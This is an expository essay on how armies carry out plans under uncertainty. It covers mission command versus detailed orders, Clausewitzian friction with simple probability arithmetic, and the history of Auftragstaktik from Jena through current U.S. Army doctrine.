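# Military Plans, Friction and Commander's Intent: How Large Hierarchies Follow Plans under Uncertainty

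## What does it mean for an army to follow a plan?

Armies carry out their plans through many thousands of people, most of whom never meet the person who made the plan. After the planning, roads flood, messages go astray, and the enemy does something nobody expected. Commanders have dealt with this in two broad ways. Some have told subordinates exactly what to do, so that headquarters can coordinate all the movements beforehand. Others have told subordinates what result they want and why, and have let them decide how to achieve it. *ADRP 6-0* (2012), a U.S. Army reference manual on command, calls these approaches detailed command and mission command. The U.S. Army has preferred mission command since the 1980s and traces it to a German tradition called Auftragstaktik.

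Which approach serves an army better depends partly on what people mean by "following a plan", and they may mean several things.

### The chain of command

An army is a hierarchy of units inside larger units. At the top is the supreme command, the national headquarters that decides where the country's forces will fight and for what purpose. In Germany in 1914, this was the Oberste Heeresleitung (OHL). The table shows the levels below it. "Army" here can mean either a country's whole land force or one very large formation within that force. The table's figures come from the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) and describe current American units, so they are only a rough guide to formations of the same name in earlier wars.

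| Level | Commander | Approximate size | Main parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Army | General | 100,000–300,000 | One or more corps |
| Corps | Lieutenant general | 40,000–100,000 | Two to five divisions |
| Division | Major general | 12,000–16,000 | Two to five combat brigades, usually four |
| Brigade | Colonel | 4,000–4,700 | Several battalions, including artillery, engineers and supply |
| Battalion | Lieutenant colonel | 400–1,000 | Three to five combat companies and a support company |

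A battalion contains companies of 60 to 200 soldiers, a company platoons of 16 to 50, and a platoon squads of about a dozen or fewer.

An order from an army commander to a battalion is therefore handed down four times, and each headquarters along the way turns it into several narrower orders. If an army has three corps, each corps has three divisions, each division has four brigades, and each brigade has three infantry battalions, the army has 108 infantry battalions. No general can follow what 108 battalions are doing, let alone decide it for them.

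Each level also knows things that the others do not. A battalion commander knows how tired the troops are, whether the road on the map will bear trucks, and where the shooting is coming from. Most of this never reaches corps headquarters, where nobody would have time to read it all. The corps commander knows what the neighbouring divisions are doing, where the reserves are, and what ought to happen next week. *ADP 6-0* (2019), the U.S. Army's current manual on command, gives this uneven spread of knowledge as a main reason for letting subordinates decide things, because no single person knows enough to make every important decision or could keep up with the number of them. Uneven knowledge is also a reason to keep some decisions at higher levels, because the person who sees the battle best may not know its purpose.

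In *On War*, the Prussian general Clausewitz used a case from 1797 to show how the same military move can be judged differently depending on the level from which it is viewed. The book is also the source of the term friction, for the many small difficulties that make action in war fall short of the plan on paper. Bonaparte, commanding the French Army of Italy, had pushed back an outnumbered Austrian force and pursued it across the Alps, hoping to help the French armies on the Rhine advance and to join up with them. Given what he could see, this was sound. The government in Paris could know that the Rhine armies would not be ready to move for six weeks, which made the march look extremely dangerous, because the Austrians could shift troops from the Rhine and crush him. Someone who also knew that Vienna had no Austrian reserves in front of it would have changed the judgment again, because the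 march now threatened the enemy's capital.

### Plans, orders and the words for them

A *plan* sets out in advance who will do what, where, when and with what means to bring about some result. It binds nobody until a superior turns it into an *order*, given in writing, by voice or by signal, which the subordinate has to obey.

A *detailed order* prescribes the actions, routes and timings a subordinate must follow to do a task. A *mission order* states the task and its purpose, and leaves the method to the subordinate. The difference is one of degree, and even a mission order contains some coordinating instructions. The U.S. Army treats the mission order as a technique for writing orders, not a separate type of order, and wants the amount of detail to vary with the situation. When helicopters carry troops into an attack, for instance, commanders prescribe the flight and landing in detail,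 but much less of the fighting on the ground afterwards.

*Commander's intent* is a short statement of an operation's purpose and the result the commander wants. It is meant to guide subordinates when the plan no longer fits. They can fall back on it if they lose contact with headquarters or if their orders no longer make sense.

*Initiative* is action that a subordinate takes on his or her own judgment, either without an order or by departing from one. (Soldiers use the word differently when they talk of seizing the initiative from the enemy, which means setting the pace of the fighting.) In American doctrine initiative is a duty as well as a permission, but the U.S. Army calls it "disciplined" because it comes with a condition. Subordinates should follow their orders and the plan until they realize that these no longer suit the situation. Then they should act to serve the commander's purpose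 and report when they can.

*Synchronization* means arranging separate units' actions in time and space so that they support one another. Gunners who stop shelling a hill just before their own infantry reach the top are synchronized with the infantry. *Coherence* is how well the actions of many units fit together and serve one purpose. An army can achieve coherence by synchronizing everything in advance, but also by having units watch each other and adjust as they go.

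Putting everybody under one commander helps an army act together but does not guarantee it. The glossary of the U.S. Army's *Mission Command* (2012), the predecessor of the 2019 manual, defines unity of command and unity of effort separately. Unity of command means that all forces answer to a single responsible commander, while unity of effort means coordination toward common objectives, even among people who do not share a commander. Battalions that obey the same general can still block each other's roads, and allies under different generals sometimes coordinate well enough to avoid it.

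*Mission command* is the approach to command that relies on mission orders, commander's intent and subordinate initiative. Stenson and Crisco (2019) explain in *Combined Arms Center launches new mission command doctrine* that the American army had been using the term, confusingly, for this approach, for a whole area of staff work and for the information technology behind both. The 2019 doctrine revision kept the term for the approach and brought back the older phrase "command and control" for the rest.

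### Three tests and a bridge

Suppose a battalion must cross a river by 06:00 so that its brigade can cut a road behind the enemy. Scouts saw the bridge standing at dusk, but nobody has looked since, and it may be down. A second battalion of the same brigade will attack from another direction at 06:00, and the brigade's guns will shell part of the far bank until shortly before then.

A detailed order might require the battalion to leave camp at 03:00, take the eastern track, cross the bridge with its companies in a stated sequence, and be on the far bank by 06:00. A mission order might instead require it to cross the river by 06:00, so that the brigade can cut the road before the enemy withdraws along it, and to stay out of the area that the guns are shelling.

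The next day, someone asks whether the battalion followed the plan. The question could be about steps (whether the battalion did what the order prescribed), purpose (whether the brigade cut the road and trapped the enemy), or fit (whether the battalion and the other units supported one another, or at least did not interfere with one another). When the plan is a detailed order, these three questions can easily have different answers.

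| What happens | Battalion carried out the steps | Purpose achieved | Units' actions fitted together |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bridge stands and both battalions arrive on time. The enemy left by the road during the night. | Yes | No | Yes |
| The bridge stands and the battalion crosses on time. Mud has delayed the second battalion and no one passes on the news. The first reaches the road alone, and the enemy drives it off. | Yes | No | No |
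| The bridge is down. The commander finds a ford upstream, tells brigade, and crosses by 06:00. The gunners move their fire, and the brigade cuts the road. | No | Yes | Yes |
| The bridge is down. The commander uses the ford and tells nobody, and the battalion walks into its own side's shells. The brigade still cuts the road, with needless losses. | No | Yes | No |
| The bridge is down and there is no ford. The commander reports this at 04:30, and brigade calls off the whole attack in time. | No | No | Yes |

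The steps are by far the easiest of the three to check, since a staff officer can compare the times in the order with the times in the log. Military staffs know that this can mislead them, and they keep separate "measures of performance" (did we do the task?) and "measures of effectiveness" (did it bring about what we wanted?). Neither measure would necessarily show that the battalion was under fire from its own side's artillery.

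The two versions with a ford differ only by a message. In both, the commander makes the same decision and the brigade cuts the road. American doctrine is fairly strict about deviating from orders. The U.S. Army in 2012 required subordinates who deviate to inform their superiors as soon as possible, and in 2019 it told them to weigh the benefit of acting against the risk of desynchronizing the whole operation. That is good advice, but the battalion commander at the river may not know enough to follow it, because someone who has never seen the artillery plan cannot estimate the risk of upsetting it.

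It is also hard to leave the method to subordinates in a river crossing. The 2019 manual lists "wet gap crossings", as the U.S. Army calls them, among the operations that may need detailed coordination and more central control, because many units have to work closely together in a short time. A battalion commander has much more freedom to choose the method when pursuing a beaten enemy.

The purpose test has a complication too, because each level of command has its own purpose. The battalion wants to get across the river. The brigade wants the road, and the division presumably wants the road because it hopes to destroy the enemy force that depends on it. In the first version in the table, the battalion gets what it wanted and the division gets nothing. We therefore can't say whether the purpose was achieved without specifying whose purpose we mean. I expect that many arguments about whether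 some famous subordinate was right to disobey depend on which level's purpose is used to judge him.

 

An army can also fail the purpose test without anyone having commanded badly. The U.S. Army wrote in 2012 that results are often unpredictable because the enemy has objectives of its own. A plan can fail because the enemy slips away in the night, even if every unit carried it out well, and a muddled operation can succeed because the enemy was careless.

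### What military history can prove

Most of what people believe about plans and command comes from past campaigns, which are awkward evidence because each happens only once. To find out whether a general's departure from orders lost a battle, one would have to fight the same battle again without it. Writers imagine the outcome instead. In February 1814 Napoleon beat the Prussian commander Blücher, then turned away to attack a second army under Schwarzenberg and beat that too, which was generally admired. Clausewitz was convinced that Napoleon should have kept attacking Blücher and chased him to the Rhine, and that the allies would then have retreated behind the river instead of marching on Paris. He may have been right, but there is no way to check without rerunning the campaign.

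Results also depend on the enemy, which makes it even harder to credit them to a method of command. In 1797 Bonaparte relied on the terror his name inspired and got a favourable peace. He relied on it again in 1812, reached Moscow, and met with disaster. In Clausewitz's account, years of enormous wars had by then worn down his opponents' terror of him. A historian who looked only at Bonaparte's side would find much the same boldness with opposite results.

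Accounts of a war can also mislead. Clausewitz observed that the motives behind events in war are often unknown, sometimes because the chief actor has hidden them on purpose. Generals who lose, like the German commanders of 1914, have reputations to protect. Even an honest historian writes with knowledge that the participants lacked. An essay in Military Strategy Magazine gives the example of the politicians of the 1920s and 1930s, who are hard to judge fairly now that everyone knows a great war was coming.

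The cases that become famous are not a random sample either. Popular military history, according to *Breaching the Walls of Academe*, an essay on the state of the subject, favours drama over context and too readily calls battles "decisive". Armies select as well, for their own reasons. To illustrate initiative, the U.S. Army's 2019 manual tells of the 3,400 American paratroopers who jumped into Sicily in July 1943. High winds scattered them far from their drop zones, and small groups attacked whatever they found, to such effect that the worst German reports put their numbers at ten times the true figure. It is a good story and an obvious choice for a manual that recommends initiative. Scattered soldiers who hid, got lost or attacked the wrong thing seldom get a page. (Nor is the manual careful history: it dates the battle of Jena to 1809 instead of 1806, and has France fighting Russia in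 1870 instead of Prussia.)

Clausewitz distinguished four uses of historical examples. The first is to explain an idea, and an invented case like the bridge will do for this, though he preferred real ones. The second is to show how an idea works out among the small circumstances of a real event. The third is to prove that something is possible, which takes only one undoubted fact. Sicily proves that scattered troops can do useful work without orders. The fourth is to prove a general rule, which takes far more, because the writer has to trace in detail how the cause produced the effect. Many brief examples are a poor substitute. If someone lists a dozen battles lost by an army that attacked in separate converging columns, he wrote, one can answer with a dozen won in the same way. He thought one thoroughly analysed case was worth more than ten superficial ones, and he preferred recent wars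 because more of the detail survives.

This is fairly encouraging for the questions in the table. A historian can often establish who knew what at 04:30, and whether the gunners heard about the ford, if the orders, messages and times survive. But a single campaign can't show whether battalions with mission orders do better on average than battalions with detailed ones, because that requires comparing many cases. Trainers can at least give the same order to twenty battalions on the same ground and compare what they do, although soldiers in an exercise face much less danger than in combat.

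## Why do plans fail in execution?

Clausewitz thought that plans in war mostly fall short because of many small problems at once, rather than one large one like the downed bridge the battalion faced at the river. "Everything is very simple in War," he wrote, "but the simplest thing is difficult." Each order in a plan (march ten miles, report at noon, open fire at six) can look easy on paper. He wanted to explain why an army that can carry out each of them so rarely carries out all of them on the day.

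Clausewitz's word for why plans fail, "friction", began as a complaint about colleagues. Watts (2004), in *Clausewitzian Friction and Future War*, traces it to a letter that Clausewitz wrote to his future wife in September 1806, less than three weeks before the French beat Prussia at Jena and Auerstädt. The Prussian army then had three commanders-in-chief and two chiefs of staff, and the opinions of others constantly obstructed Scharnhorst, the reforming officer who had taught Clausewitz. By the time Clausewitz wrote *On War*, he used the word to cover far more than quarrels among generals.

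### The traveller and the walker

Clausewitz describes a traveller who expects to cover two more stages, four or five leagues, on the high road with hired horses before the day ends. At the next-to-last station he finds no horses, or very bad ones. The country is hilly, the roads are poor, the night is dark, and he is glad to reach the next station and some miserable lodging.

Each of the traveller's mishaps is ordinary, but they make one another worse, since a man with bad horses is still in the hills after dark. His plan fails even though he meets no enemy, whereas Moltke the Elder, a later Prussian chief of staff, was talking about battle when he famously remarked that no plan reaches with certainty beyond the first encounter with the enemy's main force.

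Clausewitz also compares action in war to walking in water, which resists every movement, so a man does badly at something he has done all his life. With better information the traveller might have sent ahead for horses, but a man in water has no particular obstacle to remove. Clausewitz likens a good theorist to a swimming master who teaches strokes on dry land, where they look ridiculous to anyone who forgets about the water. He says that theorists who have never been in the water themselves teach only walking, which everyone already knows.

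### Danger, exertion, information and friction

At the end of Book I, Clausewitz lists four things that make it hard to act in war: danger, physical exertion, information and friction. He then groups their effects under the term "general friction", so he uses "friction" for both the whole and one of its parts.

Danger makes it harder to think clearly and act effectively, even for people who are not under fire. In Book II of *On War*, Clausewitz argues that a commander feels the danger to everyone under him, imagines it in advance, and feels it more heavily because he is responsible. A general at a safe headquarters may therefore hesitate over a decision that looked easy when he made the plan.

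Physical exertion weakens soldiers' judgment as well as their bodies. Clausewitz noticed that it also misleads young soldiers, who tend to take unusual fatigue as a sign that someone in command has made a mistake.

Clausewitz compares planning in war to working in twilight, where fog or moonlight makes things look bigger and stranger than they are. Beyerchen (1992), in *Clausewitz, Nonlinearity and the Unpredictability of War*, interprets the "fog" of war as distortion and overload more than a shortage of information. A false report can lead a commander to the wrong decision, and many contradictory reports can stop him from deciding at all.

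Friction in the narrow sense is the resistance inside one's own forces. Clausewitz wrote that a battalion remains a number of men, and that even the least important of them can cause a delay or worse. In theory, discipline makes them a single unit for which one zealous officer is responsible. Danger and exertion make delays and failures much more likely. A commander with an iron will can overcome the resistance, but doing so wears out his army.

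Clausewitz thought that only habituation to war could reduce friction in an army. He compared experienced soldiers to people whose eyes have adjusted to a dark room in which a novice sees nothing. No general can give his army this experience at once. Peacetime exercises are a weak substitute, but they help if they include some real causes of friction and make junior leaders use their judgment, because meeting a difficulty even once makes it partly familiar. He also advised states long at peace to hire a few foreign officers with recent experience of war, or to send some of their own officers to wars elsewhere.

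### Why planners cannot write rules for it

Some theorists of the time hoped to eliminate the uncertainty through calculation. Watts recounts that the Prussian writer Bülow told commanders to draw lines from the two ends of their army's base to its objective and measure the angle where the lines met. He said that if the angle was 90 degrees or more, victory was as certain as anyone could reasonably expect.

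Clausewitz called the geometrical results of some theories of war "utterly useless". These theories assumed fixed quantities where everything varies, counted only material things, and considered only one side. In war, courage and fear affect judgment, and they vary between people and in the same person over time. The enemy's reactions inherently work against any regular plan, and nobody can be sure of the data. He concluded that no theory could support a commander at every point. Theory should educate a commander's mind beforehand rather than direct him on the battlefield.

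Clausewitz thought rules worked better at lower ranks. A junior officer has fewer ends and means to choose between and can see most of what matters, whereas a commander-in-chief must rely on judgment for almost everything. This complicates the usual case for giving subordinates discretion. Junior officers are best placed to see that a plan no longer fits, but by his account their decisions are also the easiest to write rules for.

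### How small failures accumulate

Clausewitz's argument needs no figures, but a little arithmetic shows how much it can explain. Suppose a plan has 50 steps, each step works 99 times out of 100, and the plan fails if any step does. Suppose too that the steps are independent, so that the failure of one makes no difference to the others. The chance that they all work is then 0.99 multiplied by itself 50 times:

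0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.605

If a plan has 50 steps that must all work, and each independently has a 99 percent chance of working, the plan works about 60 percent of the time, although nobody responsible for a single step would think that step risky. With 100 steps, the figure is about 37 percent. For a 50-step plan to work 90 percent of the time, each step would have to work about 99.8 percent of the time.

The steps of a real plan are not independent, because one cause can make several of them fail. In one of Clausewitz's examples, fog hides the enemy, keeps a battery from firing at the right moment and stops a report from reaching the general. In an extreme case, fog ruins all 50 steps one day in a hundred, and nothing else ever goes wrong. Each step still works 99 percent of the time, but now the whole plan does too. When steps share causes of failure, something goes wrong on fewer days, but more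 steps fail on each of those days.

When failures tend to happen together, a plan that needs every step to work is more likely to succeed. A plan that relies on backups is less likely to succeed, because whatever stops the first unit can also stop the reserve. If two battalions each have a 10 percent chance of not arriving, and the causes are unrelated, both will fail to arrive one time in a hundred. If they use the same road and the only danger is a flood on it, both will fail to arrive one time in ten.

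One failure can also cause another. Clausewitz's battalion that marches eight hours in the rain instead of three arrives exhausted as well as late. The chance that every step works is still 60 percent if each step has a 99 percent chance of working when everything before it has gone right. But if the steps were independent, about three-quarters of the failed plans would have only one failed step, whereas many more will have several when one failure leads to the next.

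The calculation also assumes that nobody corrects a failure, which is too pessimistic. The table shows what happens if people notice some failures and correct them in time.

| 50 steps, each working 99% of the time | Chance that the plan works |
|---|---|
| Nobody repairs any failure | 60.5% |
| People repair half of the failures | 77.8% |
| People repair four in five | 90.5% |
| People repair nine in ten | 95.1% |

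Repairing four in five failures does as much good as making every step fail one-fifth as often. Repair is often more practical, because an army cannot prevent some causes of failure, such as rain. But it requires someone who notices the failure, has the means to fix it, and has permission to act. The repair must also fit with what other units are doing, and the unreported crossing at the ford did not.

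Slack in a schedule gives people time to fix problems. If ten battalions must all be in position before an attack, and each has a 95 percent chance of being on time, the chance that all ten will be on time is about 60 percent. If an extra hour raises each battalion's chance to 99 percent, the chance for all ten rises to about 90 percent. But the enemy gets the extra hour too, and an hour is not enough for a battalion running five hours late.

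### Is friction a permanent part of war?

Watts, an analyst and retired U.S. Air Force officer, argues that friction is structural, meaning that it comes from features of war that better staff work and equipment cannot remove. Planning mistakes, by contrast, could in principle become rarer as staffs learn.

His main modern case is the 1991 Gulf War, in which an American-led coalition drove the Iraqi army out of Kuwait. The coalition won its ground offensive in 100 hours, but friction still hampered it. General Schwarzkopf, the coalition's commander, wanted a fast advance, but the commander of one of the main armoured corps stopped for the first night. The weather was bad. Key coalition commanders expected the Iraqis to stand and fight, but they withdrew. By the fourth day Schwarzkopf did not know where his leading forces were, and part of the Republican Guard, the Iraqi force he most wanted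 to destroy, escaped.

Watts blames such failures partly on how knowledge is scattered. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued that central planners can never collect all the information a market uses, because it is spread among countless people and some of it comes into being only when they face a choice. Watts thinks the same is true of battle. After the 1991 Gulf War, analysts argued for years over whether the coalition had done enough damage to stop the Republican Guard from threatening Iraq's neighbours. The answer became clear only in October 1994, when Guard units with surviving tanks moved towards Kuwait again. Nobody could have been certain of it in February 1991, because it depended partly on what Iraq later chose to do. Other knowledge is hard to pass on. Aircrews who fly together learn how their colleagues react to surprises, but they could not write most of it down.

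Watts also points to human limits. By the last night of the ground offensive, many commanders had slept little for four days, and the same corps stopped more than six hours before the official ceasefire. The U.S. Third Army's historian recalled a remark that Confederate soldiers in the American Civil War could stand almost anything for four days and then cracked on the fifth. Watts treats the similarity as a sign of a biological limit. Two cases are weak evidence for a four-day limit, and he accepts that troops who get enough sleep can keep going longer. The broader claim that exhausted people make worse decisions is much more plausible.

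The historian Beyerchen approaches friction through mathematics. In a linear system, effects are proportional to their causes, and the whole equals the sum of its parts. Nonlinear systems lack one or both of these properties. Some are so sensitive to their starting conditions that differences too small to measure lead to completely different results. Beyerchen's example comes from *On War*, where Clausewitz compares his theory to an object suspended between three magnets. A pendulum swung over three equally strong magnets obeys Newton's laws, but it will almost certainly never follow the same path twice, and you can predict only the general kind of pattern.

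He finds two ideas in Clausewitz's friction. One is dissipation, meaning that an army's performance decays unless its leaders maintain it through training, inspections and orders. The other is noise, which garbles orders on the way down and reports on the way up. Either way, a tiny incident can have a large effect, and nobody can work out beforehand which incidents will matter. In the 50-step calculation, by contrast, a planner could at least list the steps and their risks. *War Is the Storm* (2022) goes further by putting complexity, of which nonlinearity is only one part, at the core of Clausewitz's theory.

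Beyerchen shows that this reading fits Clausewitz's text, but that doesn't prove it fits war. Watts describes the most concrete support, a computer model by James Dewar, James Gillogly and Mario Juncosa of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. In the model, two sides, Red and Blue, inflict losses on each other according to a fixed formula, and each calls for reinforcements when its losses or the balance of numbers passes a set threshold. Against 500 Blue troops, Red won when it started with 884 troops but lost when it started with 1,623, and the winner changed many times between those two starting numbers. These reversals generally disappeared when the researchers scripted the reinforcements in advance instead of letting them depend on how the battle was going.

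The paper warns against assuming that real battles behave like its model. Still, the model suggests a drawback of correction that is missing from the table above. Commanders who respond sensibly to events may make the battle as a whole harder to predict. An army that sticks to its plan is easier to predict, but the predictable result may be defeat.

### Does friction explain too much?

A historian can blame friction when a plan fails and say there was less of it when a plan succeeds. Because the concept fits every outcome, it can't be used to predict any of them. Watts acknowledges a related complaint, that the concept covers too much of war to be a precise tool, and responds by reducing its sources to three: human limits, scattered information and nonlinearity. This list is tidier, but a historian could fit it to any failure just as easily.

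If friction is defined as the gap between the plan and the result, then blaming friction for a failure only repeats that the plan failed. An article in War on the Rocks avoids this by using the word for whatever causes the gap. That works only if someone can observe those causes independently of the result, for instance by finding out how tired the soldiers were or how late the reports came.

On those terms, Clausewitz's theory makes testable predictions. Units should fall behind their timetables even when there is no enemy. They should fall further behind as danger and fatigue increase, and experienced units should do better than novices with the same orders. If trainers ran that last comparison many times and found no difference, Clausewitz would be wrong that experience reduces friction, and it was the only remedy he named. A commander cannot use the theory to predict which step will fail,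 but can still estimate how much delay to allow for, much as an insurer can set premiums without knowing which houses will burn down.

Watts's own claims are harder to test. He argues, for example, that friction will keep the "potential" to decide between success and failure as long as human limitations remain part of war. A war in which friction decided nothing would not contradict that. He also writes that his opponents would have to overturn the second law of thermodynamics and Gödel's incompleteness theorems in mathematical logic, among other things. Even if such results rule out perfect prediction, they are irrelevant to whether fewer battalions arrive late now than a century ago.

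His air-combat figures are better evidence, because they could have fallen as aircraft and missiles changed enormously, but apparently did not. Two fighter pilots of the Second World War, one American and one German, estimated that 90 and 80 percent of victims, respectively, never saw their attacker. Analysts of 112 air fights over Southeast Asia between December 1971 and January 1973 found that 81 percent of the crews shot down had noticed the attack too late or not at all. However, the Second World War figures are pilots' impressions, and both sets cover only crews who were shot down, so they don't show how often surprise happened per flight.

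Watts also compares the 1991 campaign with Germany's defeat of France in 1940. He judges that the gap between the winner's friction and the loser's was about the same in both, and he considers this gap more important than either side's total. He may be right that the gap matters more, but it would have stayed the same if both sides' friction had fallen by the same amount.

To show that friction had fallen, researchers would need to choose their measures before an operation began. They could record the share of scheduled tasks that units finish on time, how far units are from where headquarters believes they are, and how long a report takes to reach someone who can act on it. They would have to compare plans with similar slack, because a staff can improve punctuality by writing looser timetables. The danger and the quality of the enemy would also have to be similar, since an easy win over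 a weak opponent shows little about the winner's friction. Improvement in all three measures over many operations would be good evidence that friction had fallen. *Clausewitzian Friction and Twenty-First-Century War* (2024) argues that new technology may reduce some kinds of friction and amplify others, so improvement in only one measure would be weaker evidence.

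## What does a commander's intent tell subordinates?

Modern armies use the commander's intent to tell subordinates the purpose of an order. A junior officer who has to repair a failing plan without reaching headquarters needs to know that purpose, and also needs permission to depart from the order. The Prussian army spent the century after 1806 working out rules about that permission.

### From Jena to Moltke

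At Jena in October 1806, a Prussian division halted within range of French skirmishers and formed its line as if on parade. The French marshal Ney pushed his troops in between two other corps without orders. This may have been unwise, since his leading units got too far ahead and his neighbours had to fight their way up to relieve them, but the French won. *Initiative Within the Philosophy of Auftragstaktik* (Sonnenberger, 2015) begins its history of the German tradition with this battle because the defeat brought reformers under Scharnhorst and Gneisenau to power in the army. They wanted officers able and eager to act independently.

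The size of armies gave them another reason. Frederick the Great never commanded more than about 60,000 men in a single battle and could direct them from a hill. Napoleon's generation had to spread much larger armies over many roads so that they could move and find food, and nobody could see a whole army at once.

The reformers created the General Staff and gave officers a higher education, but the drill regulations changed more slowly. Under the 1812 regulations, skirmishers, who fought spread out ahead of the main line, had to rely on their own judgment because no formation guided them. The 1847 version was nearly twice as long, but it added only more prescribed forms and no new ideas.

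Helmuth von Moltke the Elder became chief of the General Staff in 1857. His staff drafted the 1869 *Instructions for Large Unit Commanders*, which covered divisions and larger formations, and he heavily rewrote parts of it. Moltke held that, in general, "one does well to order no more than is absolutely necessary", because situations change too fast for long, detailed orders to stay valid. The higher the headquarters, the shorter and more general its orders should be, with each level below adding whatever precision it needed. He thought it absurd for an officer to wait for orders when none could arrive, though he believed officers usually did the most good by carrying out their superior's will. In a passage the U.S. Army still quotes, he also warned that a commander who keeps intervening takes over other people's work and ends up with more than he can do.

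Officers learned the same lesson from the General Staff's historical case studies. In February 1864, during the war against Denmark, Prince Friedrich Karl reached his objective by nine in the morning and decided to attack the fortified town of Missunde at once. The attack failed, and his force suffered nearly 200 casualties. Moltke later judged that a crossing there had been impossible, but the staff still praised the prince's enterprise and independent decision. A young officer reading this would have gathered that his superiors would forgive a bold failure. However, General Steinmetz's conduct in 1870 showed how badly a bold subordinate could upset a larger plan.

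Some officers preferred fixed tactical forms. The older practice of fighting in closed lines was called Normaltaktik, and as late as 1906 Freytag-Loringhoven, who headed the General Staff's historical section, complained that the army had slipped back towards parades and outdated tactics even after its victories of 1866 and 1870. There was a serious case for fixed forms, because infantry had to cross open ground while losing many men, and Sonnenberger accepts that independent action threatened the cohesion and discipline they needed to keep going. A formation is also much easier to inspect than judgment. But modern rifles and artillery made closed lines an easy target, and once the men spread out, their officers could no longer control them all by voice.

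Emperor William II opposed the fixed forms in his foreword to the 1888 infantry regulations. He threatened to retire officers who restricted the freedom that the regulations deliberately allowed. Superiors were to punish breaches of the drill rules, but to correct misunderstandings about battle tactics by teaching. A battalion commander now gave each company a mission and left the method to its captain. The commander was to intervene directly only when an obvious mistake or misunderstanding threatened to take the battle in a direction he did not want.

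### The rule of 1906

Sonnenberger finds no use of the word Auftragstaktik itself before 1906, when the army issued new infantry regulations. These specified exactly two cases in which a subordinate had a duty, and not merely a right, to depart from an order: when he had to conclude that the officer giving it could not see the circumstances well enough, and when events had made it obsolete. He had to report the change to his superior, and he bore full responsibility for not obeying.

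How far a subordinate could depart from an order depends on one word of the translation. Sonnenberger (2014), in *Mission Command During the War of Movement in World War I*, gives the duty as "not to obey but to alter" the execution of the order, while his later book has "or" instead of "but". The subordinate must report in both versions. With "or", he may drop the order altogether, whereas with "but" he has to replace it with a changed version.

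The passage before the rule warned officers not to make arbitrary decisions without regard for the whole, or substitute a know-all manner for obedience. But the passage after it told all leaders to remember that inaction and neglect were more serious than choosing the wrong action. An officer who found a bridge broken and did nothing, because his order mentioned only the bridge, could therefore expect blame.

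Officers therefore had to decide whether an order was obsolete before they knew the result, but their superiors would judge them once the result was known. In the present German army, according to Sonnenberger, a subordinate may depart from the mission if the situation has changed fundamentally, he has to act quickly, and he cannot get a decision from above in time. To recognise such a change, he asks whether the commander would have given the same mission had the commander known how things would develop. He can apply this test at the time, but only if he knows what the commander was trying to achieve.

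In 1910 the army revised Moltke's *Instructions*. The 1869 version had bound subordinates unconditionally to keep their superiors informed. Sonnenberger shows that the revision relieved units in combat of the responsibility for keeping information flowing. The army expected them to report out of self-interest, and encouraged higher headquarters and neighbouring units to send liaison officers to collect whatever they needed. Under the infantry regulations, an officer who departed from an order still had to report doing so. But the relaxation of the general duty to report mattered in 1914, because it applied in the middle of a fight, when officers have most reason to depart from orders.

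### From the German army to NATO

Colonel von Lossberg, a German staff officer, determined that a report or order took eight to ten hours to travel one way between the front-line trenches and a division headquarters, which supported the case for letting subordinates decide. Under the defensive doctrine the German army adopted in the winter of 1916–17, the battalion commander at the front could order a counterattack or pull back his outposts without asking permission. He also took command of any reinforcements that arrived, even if their own commander outranked him.

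The 1933 manual *Truppenführung* ("troop leading") repeated much of the 1906 text almost word for word, including the warning against arbitrary decisions, which the army had left out of its 1921 manual. It added that a mission with several tasks easily distracted people from the main one. It also added that a superior should leave his subordinates free to act as long as this did not endanger his intent, but should not pass down decisions that were his own to make.

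A subordinate who departed from his orders still bore sole responsibility for doing so, and under Hitler that could be fatal. In December 1941 General von Sponeck was holding the eastern end of the Crimea and twice asked permission to withdraw. His army commander, Manstein, refused. When Soviet troops then landed in strength behind him, Sponeck withdrew and informed Manstein. Manstein ordered him to stop, but the order never reached him. A court under Hermann Göring sentenced Sponeck to death. Hitler reduced the sentence to six years in prison, but Himmler had Sponeck killed in 1944.

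Sponeck's lawyer asked the court to consider the situation when Manstein refused to allow a withdrawal, how it had changed by the time Sponeck acted, and whether Sponeck could assume his decision fitted Manstein's general idea. Sonnenberger considers the withdrawal militarily sound and the trial political. The lawyer's questions are good, but they protect a subordinate only if his superiors are willing to ask them.

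After the Second World War, many Western armies studied Germany's early victories. According to Rosseels's *Moltke's Mission Command Philosophy in the Twenty-First Century* (2012), they concluded that mission command, the German way of commanding, was central to leading troops in fast and uncertain fighting, and several wrote it into their doctrine. The victories are rather weak evidence for that conclusion, since Germany lost the war with much the same manual, but the idea still spread widely within NATO. When Rosseels, a Belgian major, was writing an infantry manual in 2009, most of the officers he consulted insisted that he include mission command. He also found that armies define and apply it differently.

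The Americans had some of these ideas before their postwar study. The U.S. Army's 1905 field regulations already called for orders to stress the object and "leave open the means to be employed". Its 1941 manual warned that inaction and neglect of opportunities would earn more severe censure than an error of judgment, in a sentence so close to the German one of 1906 that it was probably borrowed.

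### The current American doctrine

The U.S. Army's 2019 manual defines mission command as a way of commanding that lets subordinates decide and act without central direction, as far as is "appropriate to the situation". This qualification lets a commander allow less freedom when, for instance, troops are poorly trained or units have not worked together before. It also makes it hard to show that a commander is ignoring the doctrine, because someone who controls everything can say that the situation required it.

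The manual lists seven principles: competence, mutual trust, shared understanding, commander's intent, mission orders, disciplined initiative and risk acceptance. A commander can write only two of these, the intent and the mission orders, on the evening before a battle. Competence takes training. Trust comes from shared experience, although units that have just met may have to start by assuming that they all learned the same doctrine. Shared understanding, a common view of the situation and its problems, fades unless people keep talking. Disciplined initiative is the subordinate's responsibility, and risk acceptance is mostly the superior's. Risk acceptance excludes gambling, which the U.S. Army defines as risking the force without a reasonable level of information about the outcome.

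The American rules for departing from orders resemble the German ones of 1906, with more attention to time. If there is time, the subordinate should describe the new situation to the commander and recommend what to do, so that the commander can work out how it affects everyone else. A subordinate who cannot reach the commander, or who sees an opportunity about to vanish, must depart from the order. A subordinate who is unsure whether to call first or act should act, provided the action stays within the commander's intent.

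The two armies differ more over who is responsible for the result. Under the 1906 rule, the subordinate bore full responsibility for not obeying. In American doctrine, subordinates are accountable for how they use their authority, but the commander remains responsible for everything they do and cannot delegate that responsibility. This ought to make subordinates more willing to act, but also make commanders more tempted to interfere. The U.S. Army's solution is for commanders to let subordinates make honest mistakes in training, before lives are at stake, so that both learn how far they can rely on each other.

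### Purpose, key tasks and end state

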